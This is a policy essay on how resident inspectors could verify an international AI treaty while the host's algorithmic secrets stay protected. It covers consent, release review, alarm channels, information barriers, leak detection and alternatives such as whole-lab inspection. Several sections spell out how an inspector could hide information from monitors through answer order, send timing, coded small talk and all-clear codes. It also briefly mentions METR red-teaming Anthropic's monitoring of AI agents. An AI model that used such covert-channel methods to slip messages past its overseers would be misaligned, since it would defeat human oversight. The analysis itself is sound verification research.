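The people who do come will be under strain. Sanders describes a close-knit group of polite, healthy colleagues at Votkinsk, but they had outings and could speak freely to their own side. AI inspectors would have fewer outings and less freedom to talk. The hold may be worse than the tour, since inspectors would spend it waiting. Private rooms, exercise, useful work and a counsellor who reports to neither government would all help. A fixed release date matters most, because a person can plan for 180 days, but a hold that the host can extend by a month at a time would wear down almost anyone.

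People who live beside each other also become friends. The Soviet Defence Ministry hired young women with language degrees to work with the mostly male American teams, and at least half a dozen marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. This probably did little harm to the inspections, because inspectors were checking physical measurements, such as whether a missile stage was 2.87 metres long. An AI inspector has to judge whether an odd piece of code is an innocent experiment or part of a forbidden one, and someone who likes the engineer who wrote it may accept a weak explanation. The inspectorate could require inspectors to declare close relationships and move those who have one. It could also have two inspectors review the same code separately, without knowing each other's conclusions.

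A host's intelligence service could exploit the same closeness on purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported that counterintelligence officers were among the American hosts of Soviet inspectors in 1988. Such officers have a legitimate job catching spies among the visitors, but after months of watching inspectors in their living quarters, they would also know who drinks, who has debts and whose marriage is failing. They could use that knowledge to persuade an inspector to overlook a violation. Listening devices would let them hear which files the team found suspicious in time to remove evidence from them.

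Inspectors therefore need at least one room where they can talk about their findings, which the inspecting party has built from its own materials and checks regularly. The host loses nothing by this, since everyone in the room already lives under restrictions. Working in pairs, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, makes it harder for anyone to approach an inspector privately. The inspecting party should pay off inspectors' debts before they leave for the site, if it can, and question them about any such approaches when they come home.

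Some emergencies will leave no time for a security check. At Votkinsk the Americans brought their own medical staff, and Sanders spent much of her time finding out what Soviet hospitals could do. An AI residence would need a clinic, and the parties should agree in advance on a hospital for anything the clinic cannot treat. A colleague and an escort could ride in the ambulance and stay with the patient. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), from another arms-control treaty, has a clause for emergencies that require inspectors to travel. The case is harder if an inspector's parent is dying, because the inspector may need to cross a border and spend days in private with relatives. The host might accept an escorted trip. If it refuses, the inspector should still be able to go, under the rules for leaving early.

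### Why inspectors must be free to leave

Inspectors have committed no crime, so a state that locks them in against their will is detaining them arbitrarily. It would also be holding dozens of a rival's citizens in any future crisis, which is reason enough for the rival not to send them. Confinement therefore requires the inspectors' consent. They must be able to open the doors from the inside, and the treaty can only set the consequences for leaving early.

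Inspectors can't meaningfully consent unless they know the terms, so before they sign they should see the rules on trips, calls, visits and medical care, and the latest date on which the hold can end. It would also make sense to ask for their consent again after a week or two in the residence, before they read any code, because anyone who changed their mind at that point would know no secrets and could go home the same day.

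A later resignation is a bigger problem. An inspector might leave for honest reasons, but a rival government could also tell one to resign soon after reading the host's best idea. The treaty could require the inspecting party to lodge a bond for each inspector and forfeit it if the inspector leaves before the hold ends. It could also require the post to stay empty until the inspector's tour was due to finish. But these penalties would give the host a reason to drive inspectors out. A cheating host that wanted fewer inspectors reading its material could cancel trips and let the heating fail until people quit.

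Someone else would have to judge why the inspector left. The INF Treaty's joint body for disputes, the Special Verification Commission, spent much of its first 18 months on problems at the two factory gates. A similar commission could hear complaints about living conditions. If it found that the host had caused a resignation, the inspecting party would keep its bond and send a replacement immediately. Two rivals with equal votes may never agree, so the commission would need a neutral member to break ties.

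Inspectors' usual legal protections also limit what a host can do. The INF protocol gave inspectors a diplomat's immunity from the host's courts, which only the inspecting state could waive. It also made their living quarters, offices, papers and correspondence inviolable, so the host could not enter the rooms. If the host believed an inspector had broken the rules, it could have them sent home and removed from the list of approved inspectors. The later START treaty on long-range missiles had the same remedy, according to the text on the Federation of American Scientists' site.

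These protections are needed because a host that can arrest inspectors or read their notes can stop them from finding anything. But some protections conflict with confinement. For example, a host that may not open an inspector's letters cannot check them for secrets. The inspector's consent to such checks may not be enough, since the immunity belongs to the state that sent the inspector. The treaty would have to say that correspondence leaving the residence goes through release review.

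Papers are easier to deal with. Under the treaty, notes made in the reading room could belong to the inspection and stay in its safe, while diaries and family letters in the bedrooms remain private. The host would then search inspectors at the door of the reading room but not search their quarters. The host should also search inspectors at the outer gate when they leave the residence, because it could not look in their quarters for a note smuggled past the first search.

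Under the INF protocol, even after inspectors went home, they also kept their immunity for anything they had done as part of their official duties. An AI treaty would have to state that passing on the host's secrets is not an official duty. Otherwise the inspectors' own government could claim that it was.

### After the inspectors go home

When the hold ends, the host loses physical control over the inspectors and depends on their promises. INF inspectors promised not to disclose what they had learned without permission from the inspecting party, even after their posting ended. This kept their findings from the public but left their own government free to use everything they had seen. That made sense because their job was to tell Washington or Moscow what had come through a gate. In an AI treaty, inspectors should need the host's permission to reveal algorithmic secrets but remain free to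 report findings about compliance.

Each party could also make it a crime for its own citizens to reveal what they learned as inspectors. This would work best against an inspector who sold a secret to a company. It would hardly ever work against one who told their own intelligence service, because the government responsible for prosecuting them would have benefited from the leak. The threat of prosecution is more credible when inspectors come from a third country whose government gained nothing from the leak and wants to keep its place in the inspectorate.

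The inspectorate could hold back part of an inspector's salary and pay it in yearly instalments after release, on condition that the inspector follows the rules and reports where they work. This can keep inspectors compliant for longer than the threat of legal punishment. But if an inspector stood to lose $200,000 in deferred pay, a developer that would gain months of progress from one good idea could offer many times as much.

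Limits on later employment deal with that risk more directly. The INF protocol forbade inspectors to work for personal profit, but only in the host's country. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, later became a vice president at Raytheon, an American defence company. His move did little harm because he had never been inside the factory. An AI inspector who joined a competing developer would bring a year's knowledge of the host's training code, and might use it without intending to break a promise.

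A ban could stop former inspectors from designing or training frontier models, or advising anyone who does, while leaving them free to teach, test other people's models for safety, or inspect again. The length of the ban should depend on what they saw. Inspectors who read code, and whose hold lasted until most small improvements were out of date, might need another year away from model training. Those who only watched and never read code would need no ban. The inspectorate should pay former inspectors for the duration of the ban.

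The host could check part of this from public information. A former inspector who joins a well-known developer will eventually appear in a staff list or on a research paper, but an afternoon of paid advice would not appear in either. National inspectors are the hardest to track because many will return to jobs in the government that sent them, and the host would have no way of knowing whether a nearby office was running a secret AI project.

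## Restricting what inspectors can send out

Inspectors who live at the site still have to report their findings to the inspecting party, and any report can also contain secrets. Arms-control treaties usually give inspectors a right to contact their headquarters or embassy. A treaty on AI would have to narrow that right, which is risky because a host that can block messages to protect a new training method can also block reports of a forbidden training run.

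### The right to call home

The INF Treaty's inspection protocol (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists) gave inspectors "the right throughout the period of inspection to be in communication with the embassy", using the host's telephones. At a factory under permanent monitoring, the host had to supply at least two lines and, where necessary, a radio that could reach the embassy directly. Soviet officials could presumably listen to the Americans' calls from the Votkinsk factory but had no right to prevent them.

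Chemical weapons inspectors depend less on the host for communications. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a team to contact its headquarters in code throughout its stay in the country, using its own certified equipment.

The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) is the most explicit. Under it, "no censorship shall be applied" to the agency's official communications, and inspectors may use codes, couriers and sealed bags. A later model agreement, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, requires states to "permit and protect free communications" between inspectors and the agency, including automatic transmissions from the agency's cameras and measuring devices.

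Hosts could accept these rights because the inspectors knew little that the host needed to hide. An American at Votkinsk who telephoned the embassy with the length of a missile stage was reporting what the Soviet Union had agreed to reveal. The treaties were stricter about official reports. Chemical weapons inspectors may put only facts relevant to compliance in their final report, and the monthly INF report was a factual list of vehicles and measurements. But inspectors could report anything else by telephone, so an AI treaty would have to restrict calls as well.

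The IAEA's 1959 agreement allows "appropriate security precautions" if the state and the agency both agree to them, and the later model requires communications to take due account of the need to protect sensitive commercial and design information. An AI treaty could build on these provisions by keeping the ban on censorship and defining release review as an agreed precaution, so that the host could not invent new restrictions during an inspection. Inspectors would keep an absolute right to send a finding but would lose the right to choose its wording.

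### Separate channels for reports, alarms and family calls

The parties could give each kind of message its own channel and rules. The times in this table are suggestions, since no AI treaty has tested them.

| Channel | What it carries | Who checks it first | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly report | Answers on a fixed form | The host, which may comment but not change an answer | At the same time every week |
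| Urgent alarm | One of eight types of violation | Nobody; the host gets a copy | At once |
| All-clear | A code from a prepared list | A machine | Every 12 hours |
| Explanation | Free text about a disputed finding | Both sides, then a neutral reviewer if they disagree | Within five days |
| Evidence | Logs, code and notes | Both sides | On a date set in advance |
| Private call | Family news | A monitor who can cut the line | Once a week |

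The weekly report would answer questions that both sides agreed on before the tour, such as whether any training run exceeded the permitted size. Each answer would take one of four values: compliant, violation, could not determine, or host refused access. Inspectors need the last value because a host with something to hide may prefer to refuse access. Chemical weapons inspectors can record refused interviews and unanswered questions in their reports for the same reason.

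The form should also avoid exact numbers. The UK government's *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* notes that a host declaring the contents of a warhead will usually give a lower bound instead of a precise figure. An AI inspection form could likewise record whether a run used more computing than the limit, but not how much. The limit has to stay fixed, because if inspectors could choose a new one each time, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the true figure to 1/1,024 of the original range.

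Inspectors should be able to report a forbidden run immediately instead of waiting for the weekly form, so they would have an alarm that goes out without review. The alarm would state only which of eight types of violation they found. That is 3 bits, so each alarm could leak very little of the host's information. Two inspectors might have to send it together, to prevent one person's mistake from starting a crisis. An inspector whose colleagues disagree could record a dissent on the weekly form, much as chemical weapons inspectors may attach differing observations to their final report.

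Private calls are the hardest channel to control. A monitor would notice an inspector describing a training method but would miss a code based on small talk. Suppose an inspector and a spouse agreed on 64 harmless topics before the tour, each with a number. Mentioning one topic would convey 6 bits, and ten topics in a call would convey 60. Weekly calls over a six-month tour would add up to 1,560 bits, or about 32 words. A host could probably accept a leak that small, whereas an unmonitored line would let an inspector describe a whole method in one call.

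If the host agrees, the monitor should work for the inspectorate, so that the host's intelligence service does not hear every family call. Incoming messages need much less control than outgoing ones. Families could send as many letters and videos as they liked, after a check for instructions telling inspectors what to look for.

### What fifty findings can carry

A finding with four possible values carries 2 bits, so a weekly form with fifty findings carries at most 100 bits. An inspector could send a 24,000-bit description of a training method in one page of free text, but would need 240 weeks, or more than four and a half years, to send it through the form. Over a six-month tour, the form could carry about 54 words.

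This limit holds only if inspectors can't choose anything else about the form. If they could list the fifty findings in any order, the order could carry another 214 bits, more than twice as much as the findings themselves. Choosing the minute of the week in which the form is sent would add about 13 bits. The parties should therefore fix the order of the questions and the time of sending.

Even a few bits can be useful to a rival that has prepared for them. Suppose its researchers write a numbered list of 1,024 methods that the host might be using. An inspector can then identify the right one with 10 bits. Changing two of the fifty answers from "compliant" to "could not determine" would send enough information, because there are 1,225 ways to choose which two.

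The host can make this kind of leak harder. It knows most of the true answers, so it would notice a false report of a violation. It could also ask for a day to clear up each "could not determine" before the form leaves, and inspectors who often remained unsure about simple questions would attract suspicion. But some honest doubts will remain, and a host that tried to eliminate them could pressure inspectors to approve things they did not understand. The host would do better to accept a small leak. A really new idea would not be on the rival's list, so an inspector would still have to spell it out.

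### Release review with a deadline

Fixed answers will not settle every dispute, so inspectors will sometimes need to explain themselves in ordinary language. Chemical weapons inspections show how a host can respond to a report without controlling it. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team gives the host its preliminary findings in a standard format. The host's representative countersigns only to show that he has taken note of them. The team completes its final report within ten days, and the host may attach comments but not delete anything. The report and comments reach the head of the OPCW within 30 days of the inspection.

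An AI host would need a stronger right, because it can't recover a secret by attaching a comment. But it should have to use that right quickly and precisely:

1. The inspector gives the draft to one reviewer from each side. The inspecting party's reviewer lives under the same restrictions as the inspectors.
2. Within 72 hours, the host's reviewer either approves the draft or marks the exact words that would reveal a secret and states what kind of secret it is.
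3. The inspecting party's reviewer proposes other wording. If the two still disagree, a neutral reviewer at the site has 48 hours to decide.
4. If the host misses its deadline, the message leaves as written. If the neutral reviewer misses the deadline, the message leaves without the marked words, and the next weekly form records the delay.

The inspecting party needs its own reviewer to confirm that the message sent is the one both sides approved. Otherwise the host could delete a sentence after the review and blame the inspector for an incomplete report. The weekly form could also list how many messages the host had delayed or cut. Two objections in a year would look like caution, but forty would suggest that the host was hiding something.

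Logs, code and handwritten notes can stay at the site for longer. There is a precedent for storing them in the INF protocol, under which inspectors' equipment at the points of entry stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a store that neither side could open without the other. Under an AI treaty, the parties could keep the evidence in the reading room's safe and set a release date for each item when they put it in. After the release, the inspecting party could check its inspectors' short answers against the evidence. Inspectors who knew that others would eventually read their evidence would have good reason to answer honestly.

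### When the all-clear doesn't arrive

A host planning a serious violation could ignore these rules and cut the inspectors' communication lines, so the team should send an all-clear every 12 hours. It would mean only that the inspectors are safe, free to report and able to do their work. If one did not arrive, the treaty body would telephone the site and then begin a challenge inspection.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection. But governments may hesitate to accuse a powerful state, and under the draft treaty's *Article X*, they would also need approval from a majority of the Executive Council. An AI treaty could avoid both obstacles by establishing in advance that a missing all-clear authorizes a challenge inspection.

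Broken equipment would cause false alarms. If a communication line fails on one day in a hundred, a site would miss its all-clear on three or four days a year. Six such sites would trigger about 22 inspections a year, more than the 20 that *Article X* would require one state to accept. With two independent lines, both would fail on the same day about once every 27 years at each site. A storm or power cut could break both at once, so they would fail together more often than that, but a backup radio with its own battery would help.

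The host also must not be able to fake the message. Before the tour, the inspecting party could give the team a sealed list of random codes, one for each all-clear, and give the host only their hashes. The host could then confirm that a code was genuine without being able to guess the next one. A machine at the site would check every code against its hash before sending it, because an inspector could otherwise replace the codes with encrypted secrets. At 128 bits twice a day, the inspector could send about 46,600 bits in six months, enough for nearly two full descriptions of a method.

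The same system could help an inspector under duress. Each all-clear would have two valid codes, one for normal use and one meaning that somebody was threatening the inspector. The host would hold the hashes of both codes without knowing which was which. A guard who forced an inspector to send the all-clear could not tell whether it was a call for help. A dishonest inspector could send one bit with each all-clear by choosing between the codes, but this would total only 364 bits in six months.

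The inspectorate would have to respond without exposing the inspector, for example by moving up a scheduled medical check and letting the inspector talk in private there. The threat may also come from the inspectors' own government, for example if it orders them to steal a secret or invent a violation. They would then need to reach the treaty body without going through that government. *Article X* already includes secure reporting channels that people may use anonymously, and it would require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It would also void any contract that stops someone from reporting a violation, so a host couldn't use a secrecy agreement to keep an inspector quiet.

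### Instruments that show only pass or fail

Nuclear scientists have worked for years on a similar problem. Inspectors may need to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead before a state dismantles it, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal the warhead's design. Giving inspectors free access to warheads would also break the parties' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to a paper on joint work by Britain and Norway (United Nations, 2010). The paper describes the scientists' solution, an information barrier that compares data from a measuring device with criteria set beforehand and shows only pass or fail.

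Britain and Norway began developing a barrier in 2007 and built two prototypes from a jointly agreed design, one in each country (Hoibraten 2011). The device was simple, portable and battery-powered and used parts that anyone could buy, which made it easier for both sides to examine. It tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold (UK-Norway Initiative, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*). Inspectors would learn whether the ratio is high enough without learning its value.

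The two countries built the device, but getting both sides to trust it was harder. The host has to believe that the barrier holds back the measurements, and the inspectors have to believe that it doesn't always show "pass" regardless of what is in the container. Hoibraten concludes that the barrier is only as good as the trust both sides place in it. Between 2010 and 2015, the two countries focused on how to build this trust and how to interpret the results in a real inspection.

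The United States and Britain could test such methods more safely. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) explains that a 1958 agreement allows the two countries to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, so a barrier that failed would reveal only what the other side was authorised to see. States designing an AI regime could likewise hold their first trials between allies, or on a model whose code is already public.

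Podvig reports that in the 2023 field trial in Switzerland, the instruments could show inspectors one of two results, "Absence confirmed" or "Anomaly detected". The organisers had put radiation sources in some containers to test how the procedure handled anomalies. The inspectors chose two items to measure, and the instruments confirmed absence for one and detected an anomaly in the other. Because of the anomaly, the inspectors reported that they could not rule out nuclear weapons there. They could not tell from the result whether they had found a weapon, some other source or a fault.

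An inspector who can report only through a weekly form is much like the detector behind an information barrier, in that the inspector sees everything but sends out only a verdict. Unlike a detector, a person can notice a violation that nobody thought to include in the test. However, engineers can take a detector apart to check that it reports results correctly, which they cannot do with a person.

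### Why a verdict may not persuade

A government that receives only the word "violation" may have to accuse a rival in public, end an agreement or restart its own training runs. It will want to know what the inspectors saw, because they may have misread the code or one of them may have taken a bribe. The host will deny the violation, and allies will ask for evidence that the government does not have. The word "compliant" raises the same doubts, since a team that the host has fooled or threatened would send it too.

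The Swiss trial suggests a partial answer. When the hosts refused to let inspectors into a bunker missing from the site diagram, the inspectors asked to record it. They photographed its door beside a measuring tape, using an instant camera with no internet connection. The picture was poor, but it let them conclude that the bunker was identical to others the hosts had declared for inspection. The hosts revealed very little, yet anyone who read the report could see why the inspectors were concerned.

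An AI treaty could release evidence in stages, each revealing more than the last, and stop as soon as the parties had settled the question:

1. The alarm goes out at once and gives only the type of violation.
2. Within a day, a second fixed form gives the job's number, its starting time and the building where it ran. The inspecting party can compare these with satellite images and its own intelligence.
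3. The host has three days to explain the job or stop it.
4. If the explanation fails, three neutral experts come to the site, read the evidence there and send their own verdicts. They accept the same residence and hold period as the inspectors.
5. The evidence leaves with the secret parts blacked out. The full version follows on the date that the parties set for it.

In the earlier example of a log that shows both an oversized training run and a new training method, the inspecting party would learn of the run the day it was discovered and have outside confirmation within perhaps two weeks. The method would stay at the site. If each of the three experts had a 5% chance of wrongly seeing a violation, and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong only once in 8,000 cases. The real risk would be higher because one confusing log could mislead them all.

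The stages have to be quick. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency has up to 30 days after establishing the results of an inquiry to report them to the state concerned. That is reasonable for nuclear material, which takes time to turn into a weapon, but a developer could finish a good part of a training run in that time. If the host has not stopped a suspicious job by the end of the third day, the treaty could require it to pause the job while the experts travel.

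Some governments will still not accept a verdict without seeing the log themselves. Under staged disclosure, they will see it on a set date, and other states' inspectors can confirm the finding in the meantime. If a government does not trust those inspectors either, additional procedures are unlikely to help.

### Los Alamos and a silo of one

The closest wartime example of onsite residence combined with censorship is Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the United States built its first atomic bombs. Scientists and their families lived behind guarded fences. They received their mail at a post office box in Santa Fe and could not tell relatives where they were. Censors read their letters, and security officers monitored their telephone calls.

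Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team in 1944, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Residents could leave the site on permitted trips, so Fuchs avoided the censors by handing written notes to a Soviet courier in person, in Santa Fe and during a visit to his sister in Massachusetts. He had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence since his earlier work in Britain, but the officials who approved him had not discovered this.

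Los Alamos had thousands of residents, and most had no escort in town. A host could watch a few dozen AI inspectors more closely. But the case shows that censoring letters does little good if people can meet a courier. It also shows the danger of trusting people because they belong to a friendly team. Fuchs came from an ally, while some AI inspectors would come from a rival whose intelligence service would have had months to prepare them.

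A recent example from AI involved far less control. The blog Planned Obsolescence, written by a METR employee, describes METR's first embedded red-teaming exercise, in which an outsider tests a company's defences from the inside. METR limited knowledge of the work to a "silo" of one employee. For three weeks, he kept a straight face in meetings with his manager to avoid revealing how the exercise was going. The exercise appears to be a staff member's three-week test of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, which METR reported in March 2026.

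The employee was in much the same position as an inspector who may not tell colleagues at home what he has seen. As far as the blog reports, he kept the secret without confinement or a censor. But he was only one person, and he had to keep it for only three weeks. He also wanted to keep it, and his manager was not trying to get it out of him. An inspector whose government demanded the host's best ideas would find secrecy much harder to keep. The employee's need to keep a straight face also shows that an inspector can reveal how an inspection is going without talking about it.

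Secrecy hampered METR's work on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four AI companies. The companies could redact what they had shared, and for some months only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. When the group could finally talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed. An AI inspection team that can't consult anyone outside will miss things too, so it should include enough specialists to argue with each other, even though each one is another person who could leak.

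### How a host would notice a leak

Most leaks from memory leave nothing for guards to find. The host may learn of one only when a rival publishes the method, sells a product that uses it or improves suddenly in a way that other progress can't explain. Intelligence services may find out sooner, but they can still take years, and many AI secrets would be worthless by then. American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by reading wartime Soviet messages, but he did not confess until January 1950, more than four years after his last meeting with the courier in Santa Fe.

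When two states inspect each other, the host has one more source of evidence, because its own inspectors may see the stolen method in the rival's code. If the host had added a question about this to the weekly form, they could report a match without describing the method. A careful rival would keep the method out of any code that inspectors might read, but then it could not use the method openly in its largest projects.

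Even when a rival clearly has the method, it may have found the method independently. Suppose the host thinks there is a 5% chance that an inspector leaked it. If rivals take seven months on average to find the method, as in the hold-period example, this rival has an 82% chance of finding it within a year without a leak. Seeing the method in use after a year should therefore raise the host's suspicion only from 5% to about 6%. If the rival used it within a month, the suspicion should rise to 28%, because only 13% of rivals would have found it that quickly by themselves. Most accusations based on timing would therefore be false.

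Copied details are much better evidence. If the rival also uses an odd setting that only one independent team in a thousand would have chosen, the same calculation gives more than 99%. A host could make copying easier to spot by using unusual values where the exact number hardly affects the result. It could not show each inspector a different value, since the code they read has to match the code on the machines, but it could change the values every month to learn when a leak happened. A rival that received only the main idea would choose its own settings, so this evidence would not exist.

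A match also does not prove that an inspector was responsible. Hundreds of the developer's engineers may know the same method, and a hacker could have copied the files. Logs of what inspectors read can rule out anyone who never opened the relevant file, but they cannot prove that someone who opened it disclosed its contents.

Both sides could prepare for a dispute by keeping dated records. Before the inspectors arrived, the host would give a neutral body the hashes of documents describing its unpublished methods, so that it could later prove it had the methods first. The rival could do the same with its researchers' notes. If it had reached the method before the inspector's visit, it could clear itself by revealing the notes that matched the earlier hash. A rival that refused would look more suspicious, although it might only be protecting other secrets in the same notes.

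### Sanctions when proof is weak

Since the evidence will usually be uncertain, the proof required should rise with the severity of the sanction. Under the INF Treaty, the host could have an inspector sent home on its own judgement. This worked as a quick remedy because losing one inspector did little harm. In an AI inspection, expulsion could make a suspected leak worse, because the inspector would go home remembering the host's secrets. The host should instead ask the suspect to stop work and move to the residence for inspectors on hold. The inspecting party should be able to send a replacement within days, since otherwise a host could empty the site of inspectors by accusing each one in turn.

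The IAEA's agreement suggests a procedure for cases where suspicion falls on more than one person. A state that believes someone has abused a privilege first consults the agency. If they can't agree, the dispute can go to the International Court of Justice, whose opinion both sides must accept. If the state wins, it may withdraw the abused privilege but may not prevent the agency from doing its main work. An AI treaty could follow the same principle. If an inspector used family calls to send code, the host could suspend that team's calls for a time, but the weekly form, the alarm and the all-clear would continue. A panel should decide within weeks, because the secret could easily lose its value before the court ruled.

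Stronger evidence would justify taking the inspector's deferred pay and the inspecting party's bond. If the panel found that a government had ordered the theft, that government could owe compensation for the head start it gained and lose the right to send its own nationals, and international staff would take their places. Prosecution should require proof that would satisfy an ordinary court. British prosecutors relied on Fuchs's confession instead of the decoded messages, because using the messages in court would have revealed that the codebreakers could read them. A host that learned of a leak through its own spies would also have to choose between using the evidence and protecting its source, and might prefer to say nothing.

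No sanction for a leak should end the inspections. Otherwise, a host could end them by arranging a leak, or by claiming that one had happened, just before it began a forbidden training run.

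## Alternatives to confining inspectors

The parties need residence rules, release review and sanctions because an outsider has read the host's secrets and may repeat them. They could avoid much of this burden by accepting that the secrets will leak, by publishing them, or by having machines or the host's own employees do the checking.

### Letting rival inspectors read everything

AI Frontiers argues for "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to code, logs, internal messages and records of chip use, and could question employees and examine the hardware. Setting this up might take little more than giving inspectors accounts on existing systems, since most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could have AI agents search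 this material and pass on anything suspicious. The proposal sets no limits on where inspectors live or whom they call.

This approach suits rules that depend on what a job is for. For example, an agreement might forbid AI systems from designing better AI systems by themselves. Power readings won't show whether a job breaks that rule, but the messages of the engineers who started it probably will. Inspectors could begin with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask about each one. They could also see which skills a set of training data is meant to teach, which would help them enforce a rule that allows more training in medicine but not in computer use. An inspector who sees only 150 modules in a reading room would struggle to enforce either rule.

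Whole-lab inspection also needs no new technology, so two governments that became alarmed at the same time could start quickly. AI Frontiers compares it to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because inspectors who read a developer's code and messages would learn how it builds its models, while the warhead inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them.

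A host will therefore object that it is giving its rival all of its algorithmic secrets. AI Frontiers argues that the rival can get them anyway, because if a country raced ahead, its methods would soon leak and its rival would catch up.

### Would the secrets leak anyway?

Secrets do leak. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied the company's files for a year before anyone noticed. But he took one company's hardware documents, which is far less than a steady supply of every developer's latest methods.

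Distillation is the better-documented route. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic traced to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges, aimed mainly at coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and could then use the grades to train its own model. One commercial service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of such campaigns in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

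These campaigns show how hard it is to keep out a determined rival, but copying a model's behaviour doesn't reveal how Anthropic trained it. Kratsios argued that companies relying on distillation should have little confidence in their models as American defences improve, though he had a political reason to play down China's gains. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign helped.

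The effort companies put into distillation is weak evidence that they did not already have the American developers' methods. If they had, they would have had less need of millions of exchanges, although they might still have wanted them as cheap training data.

China's seven-month lag also leaves it unclear how much China would learn from inspecting whole labs. Just Security attributes the lag partly to a shortage of chips, citing a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. If chips explain the whole lag, inspections would teach China very little, but if missing methods explain it, inspectors would be extremely useful to China.

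A host can at least work out how much a rival would already have to have stolen for inspectors' leaks to add little. In the earlier example, ten small tricks were worth about 20 months to a rival. If the rival has already stolen five of them, inspectors who report the other five save it about 10 months. Even if it has stolen nine, the last one is worth about two months. Inspectors could also tell the rival which of its stolen documents are out of date, which it often can't learn from the files.

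The argument that secrets leak anyway also applies to only some of what inspectors would see. Internal messages and logs may contain customers' conversations, unpatched vulnerabilities and details of the site's security. A rival might obtain some of this by spying, but that is much less dangerous than having daily access to all of it. The host could withhold this material, as under managed access, but each exclusion gives a cheating developer somewhere to hide evidence.

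Supporters could reply that both sides lose their secrets, so neither is worse off. That is roughly true for two equal rivals, but a leader gives up more than it receives. The leader might still accept the exchange if it feared the AI race more than losing its lead.

### Publishing the research

The transparency plan supplements *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario presents its course, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the plan's first principle is buying time and its second is "total research transparency". The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other side could audit. The public could see whatever an AI researcher could see there, such as training code or a model's design, and outsiders could run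 the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay locked away, even from the researchers.

Inspectors cannot leak information that is already public, so publishing what they would learn removes the main reason for confining them. The host can protect the model weights by banning devices.

Ajeya Cotra, the METR employee who writes Planned Obsolescence, supports the idea because METR could ask so little when it studied four AI companies for its Frontier Risk Report. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of how the company trained the model. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints and having to ask the owner whether any doors might be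 unlocked.

If the research were public, outsiders could investigate anything odd without having to justify it first. Checking compliance with a rule would become almost trivial because anyone could look. Cotra expects researchers at competing companies to be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and a motive to expose a rival. They could also look for secret loyalties that a company had trained into a model used by governments or armies.

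She concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects that the world will probably have to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors, which would again raise the question of what information those auditors may take home.

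### When both governments know a very efficient method

Some critics think Plan A publishes far too much. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, proposed keeping Chinese officials in American AI laboratories at all times, and Americans in Chinese ones. Researchers would need security clearances, and spreading what they knew would be a serious crime. The reader argued that secrecy would slow AI down because the field has advanced mainly through researchers giving their ideas away, as Google did with the transformer. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, but he was open to them if governments were willing.

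Lukas Finnveden saw another problem with the reader's proposal. Someone might discover a method efficient enough for a government to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, with chips it had hidden. Both governments would learn of the method through their officials, and each could use it without the other knowing. Both might hold back for fear of losing control of the superintelligence, but Finnveden noted that they would have to believe in the danger much more strongly than the deal had required until then.

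His worry applies equally to whole-lab inspection, and also to Plan A, where the rest of the world would have the method too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If a state hid the other 1.5%, a method that made AI 67 times as efficient would let the hidden chips do as much as all of its chips can do today. At a threefold gain a year, ordinary progress would reach that point in a little under four years. The AI Futures Project expects hidden chips to take more than a decade to become decisive, apparently in part because Plan A would also slow the search for better methods.

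Confining inspectors would limit this danger to the host government. But the inspecting party would then have even more to fear from the host, because it would not have the method itself.

### Checking computation without reading it

The parties could choose not to show the secrets to anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips over several months: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

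Checks built into the chips would reveal the most about what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips don't require replacing them, because engineers can add the devices to existing data centres.

The most detailed design of this kind comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI. It works roughly as follows:

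1. A network tap sits on the cable that connects a group of chips to the outside and copies everything that passes. It computes a hash of each batch of data and signs it, which proves that the hash came from that tap.
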